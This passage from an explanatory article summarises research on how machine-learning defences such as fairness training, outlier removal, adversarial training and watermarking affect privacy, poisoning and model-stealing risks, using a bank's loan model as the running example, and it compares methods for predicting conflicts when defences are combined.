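The conflict also depends on whom the banks distrust. If they trust the server with their updates and need to protect their records only from users of the finished model, earlier research that Allouah and colleagues cite found that privacy and robustness help each other.

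### Overfitting and memorization

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan propose a common explanation for the side effects of defences. They suggest that defences change how much a model overfits or memorizes its training data, which in turn makes other risks larger or smaller. Overfitting is the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Memorization concerns a single record:

memorization = P(correct answer if the record is in the training data) − P(correct answer if it isn't)

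If the bank's model would be right about the baker 90% of the time with the baker's record and 30% of the time without it, the score is 0.6.

The researchers list eight factors that influence overfitting, memorization or both. Four are mainly about the data: the number of records, the number of rare cases, the number of items in each record, and how much the model relies on patterns that hold when circumstances change. Three concern training: the smoothness of the function that training minimizes; how clearly the model's outputs differ between datasets, groups or models; and how far records are from the decision boundary. The last is the model's capacity, roughly its number of parameters.

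To predict a side effect, a developer looks for a factor connected with both the defence and the risk. The defence should make the risk worse if both increase or both decrease with that factor, and reduce it if one increases while the other decreases. When several factors lead to conflicting predictions, an expert has to decide which factor matters most.

Duddu and colleagues used this method to make two new predictions. The first was that fairness training would make it harder to reconstruct people's data from a model's outputs, because it makes the outputs for different groups more alike. On census data with ten items per person, fairness training raised the attacker's reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95 but lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 78%. The second prediction was that the benefit would disappear with more items per person. With 20 items, the error was 0.93 with or without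 fairness training.

They also predicted that explanations would reveal the make-up of the training data. An attacker who saw only the explanations tried to tell whether women made up 50% or 10% of the data. With 15 items per person, the attacker was right 65–81% of the time, depending on the type of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. With 35 items, the range was 50–60%. The experiment shows that explanations leak this information, but it does not show that they leak more than the model's ordinary predictions do.

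Neither test involved poisoning, where the theory is weakest. For example, outlier removal and poisoning are both more effective on a dataset with many rare cases. Applied mechanically, the rule therefore predicts that outlier removal increases the risk from poisoning, when its purpose is to reduce it. The researchers acknowledge that they have too few factors to make confident predictions about poisoning. The theory does fit reports that outlier removal increases discrimination and membership inference, but those reports come from the survey the researchers used to develop the theory, so they aren't an independent test.

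Direct measurement avoids some of these problems. Waheed and colleagues used their library to test three little-studied side effects. Removing outliers had little effect on how closely a stolen copy matched the original model. On census data, the match stayed at about 99%. Adversarial training often made copies match more closely, but it had no consistent effect on the success of attempts to infer people's race or sex. Results varied between datasets, so a bank would have to repeat the tests on its own data. It should also choose its own threshold for a meaningful change. In the race and sex tests, Waheed and colleagues generally disregarded changes of less than five percentage points, which could be too lenient for a model that decides thousands of loans.

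### Combining defences

A bank that needs protection from poisoning, privacy attacks and unfairness will probably use several defences together, and one may undo another. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, identify two ways this happens. A later defence may remove a weakness that an earlier one depends on, or it may override the earlier one's changes.

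Watermarking can conflict with adversarial training. The owner of a model can plant a harmless backdoor in it and later use the trigger to prove that a stolen copy is theirs. Adversarial training can suppress the backdoor, which removes the proof of ownership. Other pairs of defences work well together. Defences against evasion and poisoning can both reduce the influence of outliers, and researchers have developed training methods that address both attacks.

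A simple rule for avoiding conflicts is to combine only defences that act at different stages (before, during or after training). The rule wrongly allows watermarking to be combined with adversarial training, because the owner adds the watermark to the data before training and adversarial training happens later. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan developed an alternative, Def\Con, which checks directly for the two causes of conflict. They scored both methods by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognizing combinations that work and those that don't.

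| Combinations tested | Def\Con | Rule based on stages |
|---|---|---|
| 8 from earlier research | 90% | 40% |
| 30 new ones | 86% | 36% |

The rule based on stages did worse than random guessing, which would score 50% on average. The result for the new combinations is stronger evidence for Def\Con because the other result covers only eight combinations, so a single mistake changes that score by at least seven points.

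Def\Con is quick because a developer can use it without training any models, but it predicts only whether a combination of defences will be effective, not how much accuracy the bank will lose. The evaluation covered classifiers, not chatbots, and measured each defence by the risk it was meant to reduce. An outlier filter and private training could therefore pass as a combination if the filter still stopped poisoning and the training still protected privacy, even if together they made the bank turn down more of the district's creditworthy applicants.
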